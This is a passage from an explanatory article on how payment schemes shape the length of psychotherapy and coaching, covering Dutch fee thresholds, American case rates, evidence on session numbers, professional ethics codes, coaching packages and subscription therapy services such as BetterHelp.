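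They suggested how to reduce the damage. The threshold at 800 minutes was just beyond the most common length of treatment, so providers could reach it with many patients by adding a little more treatment. A threshold at 500 minutes would have tempted providers less often. A single fee for every treatment would have removed the temptation, but also given providers a reason to prefer patients who recover quickly.

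### Providers who ignored the thresholds

Remmerswaal and Zoutenbier (2015), in *Do Extrinsically Motivated Mental Health Care Providers Have Better Treatment Outcomes?*, found that some self-employed providers always ended treatment at a threshold, most sometimes did, and some ignored the thresholds. Those who ignored them treated patients for less time, earned less and reported better results. Douven, Remmerswaal and Zoutenbier (2019) published the finding in a journal article, *Do Altruistic Mental Health Care Providers Have Better Treatment Outcomes?*, which described these providers as more altruistic.

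"Altruistic" may be too strong a word, since a provider might ignore the thresholds because of a long waiting list or a dislike of counting minutes rather than concern for patients. Patients also were not randomly assigned to providers, so some providers may have attracted people who recovered quickly. Those providers would have had short treatments and good results whatever their motives.

The results are based on the Global Assessment of Functioning (GAF), a score from 0 to 100 for a person's symptoms and ability to cope with daily life. A score in the sixties means mild symptoms, such as low mood and poor sleep, while one in the forties means serious symptoms, such as suicidal thoughts. The provider gives a score at the start and end of treatment, and the difference counts as the improvement.

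Providers therefore rate their own results. A therapist who wants to look successful can score a patient low at the start and high at the end, and one who wants to justify more sessions can keep the score low. Even an honest therapist may see progress that the patient doesn't feel. Remmerswaal and Zoutenbier suggest that the fee schedule rewards inefficient or low-quality providers, but this follows from their finding only if different providers score patients in the same way.

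Still, this weakness in the scores does little to defend providers who prolonged treatment. They could have reported that the extra time had helped, but they reported smaller improvements than colleagues who had spent less time. Their own scores, at least, show no sign that their patients gained from staying longer.

### When a fifth of the patients stopped coming

In 2012 the Dutch government cut mental health spending. It stopped covering treatment for adjustment disorders, which are strong reactions to a stressful event such as a divorce, followed a year later by another group of milder problems. Treatments for these two groups had made up about 17% of the total. The government also made patients pay up to €200 more towards specialist mental health care in 2012, and lowered maximum fees by 5.5%. The number of treatments fell by about 22% among self-employed providers and 20% in institutions.

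In *Payment schemes and treatment responses after a demand shock*, Douven, Remmerswaal and Vervliet (2021) used more than four million treatments from 2008 to 2013 to test whether providers prolong treatment to protect their incomes. If they do, then after losing patients they would have kept the remaining ones longer. The self-employed would have done so most, because they lost the income themselves.

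The average length of treatment rose by 14% among the self-employed and 16% in the institutions. This does not by itself show that providers prolonged treatment, because many people with mild problems had stopped coming and those who remained needed more treatment on average. The researchers therefore compared patients with the same diagnosis, starting GAF score, age and sex. They had no group of providers unaffected by the cuts, so they projected the trend from 2008 to 2011 forwards and measured how far providers departed from it.

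| Change in 2012 and 2013 against the earlier trend | Self-employed providers | Institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Number of treatments | −29.9% | −19.3% |
| Length of treatment for similar patients | +2.1% | +7.9% |
| Average improvement in GAF score | No clear change | No clear change |

Self-employed providers had been gaining patients before 2012, so their loss looks larger against that trend than against the previous year. They lengthened treatment by only 2.1%, and their income per treatment rose by 1.1%, which could be due to chance. Among the providers who had exploited the thresholds most, income per treatment rose by 2.5%. In an earlier version, *Treatment responses of mental health care providers after a demand shock* (2019), the researchers reported a small but significant lengthening of treatment among the least altruistic providers, which they interpreted as an attempt to recover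 lost income. By 2021 they had concluded that there was no evidence of such an effect.

Profit alone doesn't easily explain these results. Self-employed providers lost a large part of their income but hardly changed how long they treated people, while salaried staff, who earned nothing extra for adding an hour, changed treatment length much more.

But the self-employed had less to gain from longer treatment than it seems. A provider who already stopped soon after 800 minutes would have had to continue to 1,800 to earn more. That is about 17 more hours of work per patient, which would be hard to justify to the patient or to oneself. Providers could therefore have cared a great deal about money and still not have prolonged treatment. We can't predict from the study what a therapist like Ruth's would do after losing a fifth of her clients, because even one extra session would earn her more.

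The institutions need a different explanation. Before the cuts they had waiting lists, and in 2010 adults waited about five weeks for a first appointment and another five for treatment to begin. When fewer patients came, the staff had more time for each one. The number of treatments fell by 19%, but the total time staff spent on them fell by only 10%. Douven and colleagues think the staff spent the spare time on the remaining patients because they believed it would help them.

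They give three reasons for preferring this explanation to a financial one. The staff had fixed salaries and long contracts. The institutions' budgets shrank much less than their patient numbers, so there was no great loss to recover. And institutions that lost more patients did not lengthen treatment more. This last point also counts against their preferred explanation, since the institutions that lost the most patients should have had the most time to spare. Managers may also have had a reason to keep staff busy, because each institution negotiated its budget with an insurer, and idle staff would have made the next year's budget harder to justify.

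The extra time had no visible benefit, whatever the motive for it. On the ten-point version of the GAF that the researchers used, the change in average improvement lay between a loss of 0.025 points and a gain of 0.013. If, for example, treatment normally raised a patient's score by half a point and every minute helped equally, treatment that lasted 8% longer would have added 0.04 points, well outside that range. The extra minutes must have helped less than the earlier ones, or not at all, or in ways the GAF doesn't measure.

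The researchers call this suggestive evidence of overtreatment, which seems about right. The GAF was their only measure of results, and the same provider gave both scores. Other researchers have found it reliable for comparing groups of patients, but critics doubt its accuracy in everyday practice. Questionnaires that patients fill in would have been a useful check, but the researchers had none for those years.

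If the researchers are right about the institutions, a salary removes the financial reason for overtreatment but not therapists' expectation that more therapy will do more good. Because of that expectation, salaried therapists with free hours may fill them with patients who no longer benefit. In the Netherlands, scarcity had kept treatment shorter, but it also meant that patients waited ten weeks.

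### From a fee per visit to a fee per patient

Dutch providers could still earn more by continuing treatment for long enough, but providers paid a case rate, which is a fixed sum per patient, could not. In late 1995 an American company that managed mental health care for insurers began to replace its fee per visit with a case rate. The health economist Meredith Rosenthal used the company's records to compare practices that switched with practices that did not. Visits per patient fell by 20% to 25] in the practices that switched, relative to those that did not, or by about two visits for a client who would otherwise have come nine times.

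The timing makes a general decline in therapy an unlikely cause. Practices that switched in October 1995 began cutting visits that autumn, and those that switched later began about two months after them. By February 1996 the later group had caught up.

Some later papers misreport this study. For example, Douven and colleagues wrote in 2014 that the providers who cut their visits received a salary, when they were paid a case rate. Unlike a salary, which only removes a reason to prolong treatment, a case rate gives providers a reason to end it sooner.

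Rosenthal also surveyed 26 group practices and networks of independent practices about how they responded. *Financial incentives may influence health care providers' mental health treatment decisions*, a 1999 summary of that work, reports that visits fell by 25% overall. The effect of the case rate almost doubled where someone closely reviewed whether patients needed more visits. Practices that still earned much of their income from fees per visit cut back less. They may not have wanted to treat patients differently according to who was paying, or the new scheme may have covered too few of their patients to make changing their habits worthwhile.

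The size of the payment mattered too. If the case rate had been $100 higher, visits would have fallen by 10% instead of 25%. The formula for when to stop doesn't predict this. Clinicians may try to give what they consider fair value for the money, and so stop sooner when the payment seems too low to cover proper treatment. The company may also have paid more for patients who needed more care, which would explain part of the difference.

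When one American group practice switched its mental health staff from salaries to fees for each visit, monthly visits per provider rose by 18%, according to a 1987 study by Jennison and Ellis that Douven and colleagues cite. Because that figure doesn't measure visits per client, it doesn't show whether the staff kept clients longer. They may have done so, but they may also have taken on more clients or left fewer gaps in their schedules, which would have helped anyone on a waiting list.

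An experiment with acupuncture avoids some of these problems because the researchers controlled the payment. In *Distribution of monetary incentives in health insurance scheme influences acupuncture treatment choices*, 50 doctors of Korean medicine decided how many treatments to prescribe, half under fee-for-service rules and half under capitation. The two groups prescribed similar numbers when no money was at stake, but once it was, the capitation group prescribed fewer than the fee-for-service group. The sample was small, and doctors may choose differently in an experiment than they would for a patient they have known for months.

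A fall in visits could mean that patients lost sessions they needed or sessions that weren't helping them. In Rosenthal's survey, patients under the case rate were more likely than others to receive medication and to be referred to a self-help programme or a community mental health centre. These may have been better for some patients than more talk therapy. They were also cheaper for the practice, which had to cover its own therapists' time out of the fixed sum but could leave much of the cost of other help to others.

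## What limits a therapist's incentive to keep clients?

Most clients leave therapy within a few months, regardless of what their therapist would earn by keeping them. For clients who stay longer, other limits on the therapist's incentive matter more, such as a waiting list, professional rules and what the client has to pay.

### How long therapy lasts

American adults in therapy averaged 11.8 visits in 2021, up from 9.8 in 2018, according to national household survey data analyzed in *Psychotherapy Trends in the United States* (Olfson and colleagues, 2025). The number varied widely. In 2021, 28% had only one or two visits and just over 17% had more than 20, according to HealthDay's *Talk therapy on the rise psychiatric meds used less often*. The survey counts only visits within a year, so it shows few visits for someone who started in December and leaves out the earlier sessions of someone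 in her fifth year of therapy.

People who completed a course in 2024–25 with NHS Talking Therapies, England's public service for anxiety and depression, had 8.4 sessions on average, according to the NHS. But PoliticsHome's *Falling NHS mental health waiting lists skewed drop out rates* explains that "completed" covers anyone who attended at least two appointments. About 1.21 million referrals led to a first session that year, and about 670,000 ended as completed courses. The two figures don't cover exactly the same people, but the number of completed courses had hardly changed from the year before, so probably more than four in ten of those who start come only once.

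*The Relationship Between Therapist Effects and Therapy Delivery Factors* covers British clients who attended between two and 20 sessions, most commonly two. Clients who completed therapy had a median of eight sessions, and those who left early had a median of four. Those who left early also improved by six points less on a depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27. They may have improved less partly because they left early, but people whose therapy isn't working also have more reason to leave.

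Researchers call it dropout when a client leaves before therapy is finished. Swift and Greenberg (2012), in *Premature discontinuation in adult psychotherapy*, combined 669 studies of 83,834 clients and found an average dropout rate of 19.7%. A 1993 review had found a rate of 47%. More recently, *Drop‐out rates in animal‐assisted psychotherapy* averaged Swift and Greenberg's figure with those from two other large reviews and got 20.6%.

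The dropout rate depends heavily on the definition of dropout. Some researchers count clients who attend too few sessions, some count those who leave before they recover, and others count those who leave without their therapist's agreement. A client who feels well after five sessions and stops coming without telling the therapist has dropped out by the last definition but not by the second. *Client predictors of therapy dropout in a primary care setting*, which sets out these definitions, cites an unpublished estimate of 31% for the English service.

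### How many sessions help

In 1986, Howard and colleagues pooled 2,431 cases and found that clients improved most in the early sessions, usually by the eighth, and that each later session added less. Robinson, Delgadillo and Kellett (2019), in *The dose-response effect in routinely delivered psychological therapies*, reviewed 26 studies of routine care and found a similar curve in most of them. The best length of treatment was between four and 26 sessions. They set the lower end at the point where half of the clients who will respond have done so, and the upper end where further sessions stop raising the response rate. Ruth's 26 weekly sessions would put her at the top of that range.

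The range is wide because clients differ so much. In this table, clients count as recovered if their score improves by more than measurement error could explain and returns to a healthy level.

| Clients or symptoms | Number of sessions |
|---|---|
| Acute symptoms | 5 for half to recover |
| Chronic symptoms | 14 for half to recover |
| Clients of university training clinics | 11 to 19 for half to recover |
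| Psychosis, treated with cognitive behavioural therapy | 20 to 30 recommended |
| One therapist's clients, two-thirds of them with personality disorders | 54 for half to recover |
| Long-standing problems of character | Fewer than half recovered after 52 |

More than half of the studies came from university clinics and counselling centres, whose clients may be younger and less ill than most therapy clients. The *Canadian Network for Mood and Anxiety Treatments (CANMAT) 2023 Update* recommends 12 to 16 sessions for most patients with depression.

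These studies don't show what one more session would do for a particular client, because researchers did not randomly assign people to longer or shorter therapy. Under the rival "good-enough level" model, people stay until they feel well enough and then leave. People who improve quickly leave after a few sessions, so the clients still in therapy at session 20 are mostly those who improve slowly. In several British services, the clients who stayed longest were the least likely to have recovered, but that doesn't mean the extra sessions were useless to them.

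If the good-enough account is right, clients do much to limit the length of therapy themselves, by leaving once they feel well enough. The account also gives therapists a respectable reason to continue with almost any client, because someone who hasn't improved by session 20 may just need more time.

How often clients come may matter more than how many sessions they have in total. *The effects of psychological treatment of perinatal depression* describes Cuijpers and colleagues' analysis of trials, which found no clear link between the number of sessions and effect size after adjusting for other differences between trials. But moving from one session a week to two, with the same total, increased the effect by 0.45 standard deviations, and a later randomised trial confirmed that frequency matters. So a therapist who suggests that a client come twice a week may be giving good advice, as long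 as the treatment ends in half the time.

### Too few sessions or too many?

More people leave therapy too early than stay too long. About 28% of American adults in therapy in 2021 had one or two visits, fewer than the low end of Robinson and colleagues' range. About 17% had more than 20, and some of them will have had problems that take longer to treat. Swift and Greenberg identified younger clients, people with personality or eating disorders, and clients of trainee therapists as most in need of help to stay.

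Therapists' income, however, depends far more on the people who stay. At an average of 11.8 visits each, 100 clients make 1,180 visits a year. The 28 with one or two visits account for at most 56 of them, or 5%, while the 17 with more than 20 account for at least 357, or 30%. Costs are similarly concentrated in Dutch mental health care, where about a quarter of people receive treatment for more than a year and 13% of that group account for 40% of costs, according to *Decision making on (dis)continuation of long-term treatment in mental health services* (Koekkoek, van Meijel and colleagues, 2019).

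It is harder to say who stays too long, because hardly anyone monitors treatment after 20 or 30 sessions. Koekkoek and colleagues point out that many people with common disorders receive long treatment, as do people with severe illnesses such as psychosis. Columbia University Mailman School of Public Health's *Study Marks Rise in Psychotherapy Outpatient Visits and Declines in Medication Use* reports that in the American survey, visits per patient rose among people with mild or moderate distress but not among the seriously distressed. The extra sessions therefore went to people who probably needed them less, although some of them might previously have given up after one visit.

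For the first couple of months, a fee per session usually gives the therapist a reason to keep the client from leaving too soon, which is also good for the client. The conflict of interest comes later and involves fewer clients, but a good deal of money.

### Waiting lists, bills and reputation

A therapist with a full schedule gains little by keeping a recovered client, and waiting lists seem to have kept treatment shorter in the Dutch institutions.

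But a waiting list doesn't guarantee that treatment ends on time. The services that Koekkoek and colleagues studied had complained that too many patients were arriving and too few leaving, yet their teams still continued treatment by default. Unlike people on the list, current patients have a say and can object to being discharged. Each new patient also brings an assessment, more paperwork and perhaps an empty hour before the first appointment.

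Ruth's own bill is a more direct restraint. She pays $150 and gives up part of a working day for every session, so each week she has a reason to ask whether she still needs to go, even if her therapist never raises it. Patients can also leave for reasons of their own. One of the Dutch patients had agreed to stay until September for a team evaluation but got tired of treatment and quit early.

Cost is an imprecise limit, though, because a session costs the same whether or not it helps. A client who is short of money may stop after four sessions when she needs 14, while a client with generous insurance may never think about the cost.

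Therapists whose clients recover quickly should in principle earn better reputations, but outsiders rarely see the results. *Psychotherapy outcomes*, an article for clinicians, warns that one or two disgruntled clients can damage a therapist's reputation on a review site, and recommends that therapists publish measured results. One therapist, Allan Abbass, did this for his first six years in private practice. Without such figures, people tend to recommend therapists they like, and clients can still like a therapist years after they have stopped improving.

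### The duty to stop

Standard 10.10 of the American Psychological Association's ethics code requires psychologists to end therapy "when it becomes reasonably clear that the client/patient no longer needs the service", is unlikely to benefit, or is being harmed by continuing. The standard is enforceable, according to the Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy's *Termination and abandonment*. The code also requires psychologists to discuss fees and the likely course of therapy as early as they can. The association was still revising the code in August 2026, according to APA's *Ethics Committee Presents*.

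Ontario's regulator, the College of Registered Psychotherapists (CRPO), has a more detailed standard called *Unnecessary Treatment*. Therapists may continue treatment only while they can reasonably expect it to benefit the client further. They should review the goals with the client from time to time, and must discuss stopping if therapy no longer works. The regulator warns that unnecessary therapy wastes clients' time and money and raises false hopes.

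Both rules rely on the therapist to notice when therapy has stopped helping. Therapists often find it difficult to tell how clients are responding, as *Young People Who Meaningfully Improve Are More Likely to Mutually Agree* notes. They also tend to be more optimistic than measurements justify, according to an article in the Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy's *treatment failure* collection. A therapist who believes Ruth needs ten more sessions breaks neither rule, even if the belief is wrong.

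A therapist who breaks the rules can face a complaint and, in serious cases, lose the licence to practise. But complaints may do more to prolong therapy than to shorten it. A client whose therapist has kept her too long may be content, and since therapy is a credence good, she may never find out, whereas a client whose therapist ends treatment against her wishes knows immediately that she has something to complain about. When an institution forces an ending, the likely complaint is "abandonment", according to the American Board of Professional Psychology's *Time to say goodbye*. Koekkoek and colleagues also found that the prospect of complaints and legal action could stop Dutch professionals from ending treatment.

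Supervision, in which a therapist discusses cases with an experienced colleague, could correct an over-optimistic view, but only in the cases the therapist brings. In the Dutch teams, professionals raised a case when they felt stuck, when they disagreed with the patient about stopping, or when both had already agreed to stop. They had no reason to raise a case they were sure should continue, so a pleasant client who came every week might never be discussed. One service avoided this by setting guidelines on treatment length that required staff to discuss whether to continue.

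### Fees and norms among Danish doctors

Professional norms can restrain a financial incentive only if they are clear about what to do. Andersen and Serritzlew (2012), in *Remunerating general practitioners with fees*, tested this idea on Danish general practitioners (GPs), who earn about two-thirds of their income from fees for services. The study compared three services across about 264 practices in the county of Aarhus from 1997 to 2006.

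Under a strong norm for ordinary consultations, GPs must see patients who have a medical problem and should not see others. The norm for house calls is weaker. GPs must visit elderly patients who cannot get to the clinic, but can decide for themselves about everyone else. Whether to offer talk therapy, for example to patients in low spirits, is entirely up to the GP. One GP told the researchers that this decision depended partly on "how our sympathy is that day".

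In October 1999, the fees for house calls and talk therapy rose sharply. Patients paid nothing for these services, so the change affected only what the doctors earned. Andersen and Serritzlew compared each practice's April and May records from before and after the rise, adjusting for existing trends.

| Service | Professional norm | Rise in fee by 2000, relative to an ordinary consultation | Change in use, as a share of average use |
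|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary consultation | Strong | None | No clear change |
| House call | Medium | 24% | +26% |
| Talk therapy | Weak | 33% | +68% |

GPs responded much more strongly where the norm was weak. The 68% rise was only about seven or eight extra sessions, because the average GP gave about 11 sessions of talk therapy in those two months, compared with more than 700 ordinary consultations.

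The researchers had also expected GPs with few patients to give each one more talk therapy even before the fee rose, to fill their time and earn more. They found no clear sign of this, but after the rise, the GPs with the fewest patients did provide noticeably more. Spare time and a weak norm apparently made little difference until the service also paid well.

The fee for ordinary consultations did not rise, so the result for them is less informative than it looks. That leaves the comparison between house calls and talk therapy, which differ in more than their norms. A house call requires travel, and the use of talk therapy was still growing after its introduction in 1995. The researchers also judged the strength of the norms from only six interviews and some written guidelines. The extra talk therapy may have been worthwhile, since some patients may previously have gone without it.

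Even so, the finding matters for psychotherapists. They have a clear duty to end therapy when a client no longer needs it, but they have no agreed way to tell when that is.

### Insurers' limits

Insurers have the opposite incentive because they save money when treatment ends. They can cap the number of sessions they pay for, or ask a reviewer to decide whether a client needs more. Reviews had a large effect among the case-rate practices in Rosenthal's survey.

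An insurer's cap on sessions can prevent waste or cut off useful treatment, depending on how many sessions it allows. With a cap of eight sessions, fewer than half of the clients in the university training clinics would have had time to recover. A cap of 20 a year would affect about one in six American clients, but they would include many of the people with the most stubborn problems. A cap also applies equally to clients who have finished their useful work and clients who are halfway through it.

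*How Do Time Limits Affect Our Psychotherapies* cites several researchers who suggest that fewer clients drop out of time-limited therapy, where everyone knows the limit from the start, than of open-ended therapy. Clients may find it easier to face painful feelings when they know when therapy will end. They may also have wanted a shorter treatment than their therapist had in mind.

Koekkoek and colleagues recorded one case in which a woman's treatment stopped after a psychologist told the team that they should end it because her funded period was over and the service would not open another. She had also not been turning up, so funding may have been only part of the reason. A nurse in the same study said that funding limits played no role, because staff started a new period if a patient still needed treatment.

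When an insurer refuses to pay, the American code still requires psychologists to prepare clients for the end of therapy and to suggest other providers where appropriate, unless the client or the insurer makes this impossible. The code does not bind the insurer, and a client who feels abandoned may well complain about the therapist.

### How therapists and clients negotiate an ending

Koekkoek and colleagues studied how people decide to end a treatment that has lasted more than a year or 30 sessions. Between 2013 and 2015 they observed 29 case conferences held by four teams in three large Dutch services, and interviewed 12 professionals and patients. Treatment usually continued unless someone deliberately asked whether it should, and even then clear decisions were rare.

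The staff had measurements of individual patients' progress but hardly used them. Instead they described patients as "stable" or "at risk". The researchers concluded that these labels reflected the professional at least as much as the patient. Professionals called a patient stable if they trusted her to cope, and at risk if they were afraid of what might happen. Sympathy also influenced their decisions. One nurse admitted that a woman did not fit the treatment programme, but gave her another chance because she was nice.

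In one meeting, a psychologist described a woman as addicted to mental health services and wanted to end her treatment. The team's psychiatrist agreed at first and suggested telling her how well she was doing and saying goodbye. Then a nurse offered to see her if that would keep her stable, and someone else proposed a social worker. The psychiatrist began to doubt whether they could stop treating her. Although nobody had presented new evidence about her condition, the team ended up planning to look for a nurse at her family doctor's practice and, if there was none, to keep her on with the team's own nurse.

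Koekkoek and colleagues saw this pattern often. There is almost always another treatment to try, and wanting to stop sounds harsh next to a hopeful suggestion to continue. Money also played a part, though less visibly. The services were paid for contact with patients, and staff knew that having too few patients would put them in a weak position. This gave them a reason to keep easy, reliable patients and let go of those who missed appointments, although the easy ones may have needed treatment least.

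These teams treated people with mood disorders, personality disorders and addictions, many of them more seriously ill than Ruth. Three other teams declined to take part, and the researchers interviewed few patients. But a private therapist faces the same uncertainty about when to stop, usually has no team to discuss it with, and earns another $150 by continuing.

The researchers recommend that therapists and patients discuss the goal, course and end of treatment early on. Only one of the professionals they interviewed clearly said this was necessary. Ruth and her therapist could, for example, agree in the first session to review her progress after the tenth, using a short questionnaire she fills in herself. They would then have to decide whether to continue, rather than carrying on because nobody had suggested stopping.

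## How do the incentives differ for coaches and subscription therapy services?

Therapists can lose their licence for breaking their profession's rules, but most coaches have no licence, because in most places anyone can set up as a coach. *Insights and Considerations for Ethics* (2025), the International Coaching Federation's commentary on its own code, describes the industry as "currently unregulated". But coaching usually has an agreed end date, unlike open-ended therapy, and the client's employer often pays and can refuse to fund more sessions.

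### Who buys coaching, and for how long

The world's 122,974 coaches take in $5.34 billion a year, according to ICF's *Coaching as a Strategic Advantage*, which summarises the federation's 2025 global study. That is about $43,000 per coach. At $244 an hour, the average fee in the 2023 study, a coach would earn that with fewer than four paid hours a week. Many coaches also do other work, which may fill the rest of their week, but few can have a waiting list. Coaches who expected their revenue to grow mostly counted on more clients and sessions, not higher fees.

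Coaching fees are higher in North America, where the 2025 study found an average of $297 a session, according to *Most coaches haven't raised their rates in >a yr* (2026), from the coaching newsletter Coachilly Mag.

A typical coaching engagement lasts four to six months, according to ICF's *Coaching an Investment in Yourself*, which cites the 2020 study. Executives stay longer. For *The Realities of Executive Coaching*, Coutu and Kauffman (2009) surveyed 140 executive coaches for Harvard Business Review, and 45% said engagements usually last seven to 12 months. Almost 88% agreed on the length before they started. With most of these coaches, the engagement ends unless someone asks for more, whereas treatment in the Dutch mental health teams continued unless someone asked whether it should.

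Employers who sponsor coaching have no reason to pay for pleasant conversations that change nothing, but they need a way to tell whether the coaching is working. About two-thirds of the coaches in the 2009 survey kept the client's manager informed, mostly through conversations and general descriptions of progress. Fewer than a third gave figures on the client's behaviour, and fewer than a quarter on business results. An employer who hears only that things are going well is not much better able than Ruth was to judge whether more coaching is needed.

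### The package and its renewal

Most coaches sell packages, at least to companies. In ICF-LA's *Executive Coaching Special Interest Group Pricing Survey* (2024), 98 of 122 coaches in Los Angeles did so, and they most often charged between $5,000 and $10,000 for six months.

Ruth's divorce coach sells a package of twelve one-hour sessions and unlimited messages for $1,500. Suppose that after eight sessions Ruth has filed her papers and needs no more help. A coach who charged $125 an hour would lose $500 by telling her so. Ruth's coach already has her money and would gain four free hours. Until the package runs out, her coach, like a therapist paid a case rate (a fixed fee per client), has a financial reason to finish early and to answer her messages briefly.

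But if the coach must refund $125 for every session Ruth doesn't use, ending after eight sessions again costs the coach $500. A fair refund policy protects Ruth if she is unhappy with the coaching, but it also restores the coach's incentive to use all twelve sessions. The federation recommends that coaches put a clear refund policy in writing and lets them set the terms.

When the package ends, the coach can earn another $1,500 by selling Ruth a second one. An hourly coach who talks her into an unnecessary session gains $125, and she can reconsider the following week. A coach who sells packages needs to persuade her only once for three months of coaching. Renewals can also bring in much more than $1,500. One Los Angeles coach charges $25,000 for the first six months and $20,000 to renew. The discount may reflect less work, because the coach already knows the client and doesn't have to find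 a new one.

Coaches can sell their clients something other than more of the same coaching. Of the 122 coaches, 93 also ran events such as training sessions, and 34 sometimes charged a monthly retainer, which works much like a subscription.

Coaches can sell a renewal more easily if the client's goal has changed. All but eight of the 140 executive coaches said that the focus of their work shifted over time. *What Can Coaches Do for You?* (2009), Coutu and Kauffman's article on the survey, quotes one who said that coaching starts with business and "inevitably migrates" to issues such as life purpose. Clients may want this, and some discover what troubles them only after a few months. But finding a purpose, unlike filing divorce papers, has no clear end, so coaching becomes more of a credence good as the goal gets vaguer.

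Some people in coaching treat long engagements as a sign of success. Neitlich (2013), in *Research*, reported an informal survey of 117 coaches by a coach-training company. In it, 60% of coaches kept clients for less than a year. He called this "a huge area for improvement" because 24% kept them for three years or longer. He wanted coaches to keep clients longer by having more impact, and clients may stay because the coaching works. But a coach who judges success by how long clients stay cannot tell whether they are still benefiting.

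*The dark side of coaching*, an article from the business school ESMT Berlin, warns that some coaches continue for the money when they know coaching is the wrong help for a client, or encourage the client to depend on them. It is hard to say how often this happens. In the 2009 survey, 40% of coaches said a client had become too dependent on them. Asked what they did about it, 25 coaches mentioned setting clearer boundaries and 17 mentioned ending the relationship early. These are the coaches' own accounts, and a coach who benefits from a client's dependence may not recognise or report it.

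### What the code of ethics requires

Standard 1.2 of the federation's current code, which took effect in April 2025, requires coaches to respect the client's right to end the coaching at any time and for any reason, subject to their agreement. A coach may offer a closing session but must not press the client to accept it.

Standard 4.3 requires coaches to watch for signs that the value of the coaching to the client has changed, and to discuss them. The commentary adds that coaches should set up regular reviews with the client, and must withdraw if the coaching no longer helps. This duty is close to the one therapists have, and it depends just as much on the judgement of the person being paid.

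The standards on agreements, conflicts of interest and value to the client don't mention dependence. Standard 4.3 covers a dependent client only if the coaching has lost its value. If Ruth can no longer make a decision without calling her coach, but finds every call helpful, the coach could reasonably conclude that nothing needs to change.

Coaches must also avoid guaranteeing success, since the commentary makes clients responsible for their own progress. This is honest, because no coach can do Ruth's paperwork for her. But it also gives a coach a ready explanation when nothing improves, and telling a client "you need to commit more" can lead into selling another package.

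According to ICF, a coach who breaks the code may have to take extra training, mentoring or supervision, and can lose membership or the credential. None of these penalties stops anyone from coaching. ICF's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists 60,198 active credentials, about half the number of coaches in the federation's global study. The code also binds members without a credential, but not coaches outside the federation. A coach who loses a credential could still lose work, especially from corporate clients, since 73% of coaches say clients increasingly expect one.

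### Do more sessions bring better results?

Coaches have little evidence to justify selling longer engagements. *The effectiveness of workplace coaching* (Jones, Woods and Guillaume, 2016) combined 17 studies and found that coaching improved outcomes by 0.36 standard deviations on average, a modest but useful effect. Neither the number of sessions nor the length of the engagement made a detectable difference to the size of the effect.

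With only 17 studies, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate effect. They also compared results across studies rather than randomly assigning people to four or twelve sessions, so the longer engagements may have involved harder problems. The finding doesn't show that Ruth's ninth session would be useless, but it does mean that a coach who tells an employer that twelve months works better than six is relying on experience rather than evidence. All 17 studies took place in workplaces, so they are a poor guide to divorce coaching.

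### Paid only if colleagues see a change

Marshall Goldsmith, a well-known American executive coach, collects his fee only if the client improves, as judged by people around the client rather than by the client. At the start, Goldsmith, the client and the client's manager agree on which behaviour to change and who will judge the result 12 to 18 months later. Goldsmith says an average of 16 people take part.

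In *Changing Leadership Behavior*, Goldsmith describes interviewing the judges, after which the client picks one or two habits to work on. The client tells the judges about the plan and keeps asking them for suggestions. The judges later answer a survey of two to six questions about whether the client has become more or less effective in those areas. He argues that other coaches' income depends too much on how much clients like them and how much time they spend coaching, neither of which is a good measure of change.

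Goldsmith isn't paid for extra hours. In *Learning From a Great Leader* (2025), he recalls that the client he spent the most time with didn't improve, so he wasn't paid. The client he spent the least time with, former Ford chief executive Alan Mulally, improved the most. If Goldsmith had charged by the hour, he would have earned more from the first client than from Mulally.

Mulally told Goldsmith that his biggest challenge was "customer selection". Goldsmith turns down executives who don't want to change, those whose companies have given up on them, and anyone who has committed an integrity violation. He refers people who want help with strategy or life planning to other coaches. He says he almost always gets paid, but a coach who accepts only motivated, successful people with supportive employers should expect most of them to improve. Without a comparison group of similar people who had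 no coaching, nobody can tell how much of the improvement was due to him. Goldsmith admits this, and says almost any coach would look good with his clients.

The judges aren't independent either. Goldsmith now spends more time with them than with the client. He asks them to let go of the past, support the client and choose something to improve in themselves. By the time they fill in the survey, they have spent a year or more helping the client succeed, and some may report to the client. He also asks them to tell the truth, but people looking for a change are more likely to see one. But a leader's colleagues have to live with the leader's behaviour, so their opinion is a large part of what the company is paying for.

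Goldsmith's method still leaves the coach with an incentive to seek renewal. Its last step is to review the results and repeat the process for another 12 to 18 months. But by then the client's company has seen a result, while most buyers of a second package have not.

Few coaches could work this way. Goldsmith can wait 18 months for a fee that may never come, partly because coaching is only a quarter of his work, but a new coach with rent to pay can't. The method also requires judges who see the client every day and know what to look for, and Ruth doesn't have 16 colleagues who could say whether she is coping better with her divorce.

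In *The case for pay-on-results coaching*, a coach describes charging clients only when they themselves feel that a problem such as anxiety or procrastination has gone for good. He had earned $40,300 in the roughly six months since July 2024. Readers objected that the income is unreliable and that clients could deny having improved to avoid paying. One also argued that people who pay in advance try harder, which would make paying only for results less effective. The coach accepted the risk of dishonest clients and suggested that coaches who couldn't should charge another way.

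He has also begun to let clients pay a small monthly fee for as long as their improvement lasts. He loses money if the problem comes back, whereas under an ordinary subscription he would lose it when the client recovered. The arrangement depends on clients being honest and willing to keep paying for a problem they no longer think about.

### Therapy by subscription

The American companies BetterHelp and Talkspace sell online therapy with licensed human therapists. Both built their businesses on subscriptions that renew until the client cancels. In 2025 BetterHelp advertised prices of about $70 to $100 a week, which usually covered a weekly live session and messages between sessions. Ruth's 26 weeks would cost $1,820 to $2,600, compared with $3,900 for weekly sessions with a private therapist. Talkspace has charged clients who pay out of pocket about $69 a week for messages alone and around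 $100 with live sessions.

BetterHelp's therapists are independent contractors. The company has paid them for minutes in live sessions and words exchanged in messages, with higher rates for those who work more hours, rather than giving them a share of the subscription. Therapists therefore work under a kind of fee-for-service, earning more when a client uses the service more, while the company collects the same flat fee from the client.

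Suppose, with invented figures, that Ruth pays the company $80 a week, and the company pays her therapist $40 a session and spent $400 on advertising to attract her.

| What Ruth does | Therapist earns | Company keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Attends weekly for ten weeks, recovers and cancels | $400 | $0 |
| Attends weekly for 26 weeks | $1,040 | $640 |
| Attends every other week for 26 weeks | $520 | $1,160 |
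| Attends weekly for ten weeks, but cancels only after 26 | $400 | $1,280 |

The therapist earns more when Ruth attends more sessions, while the company earns more when she pays for longer and attends less. The company therefore profits most from clients who have recovered and forgotten to cancel. Both lose income if Ruth recovers and leaves after ten weeks, but the therapist may lose little if the company sends someone new the following week. The company has to pay for more advertising to find that new client.

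Subscription therapy services spend heavily on advertising, so they need clients to stay long enough to recover the cost of attracting them. BetterHelp took in about $1 billion in 2024, and its owner, Teladoc Health, spent roughly $700 million on advertising and marketing that year, most of it for BetterHelp.

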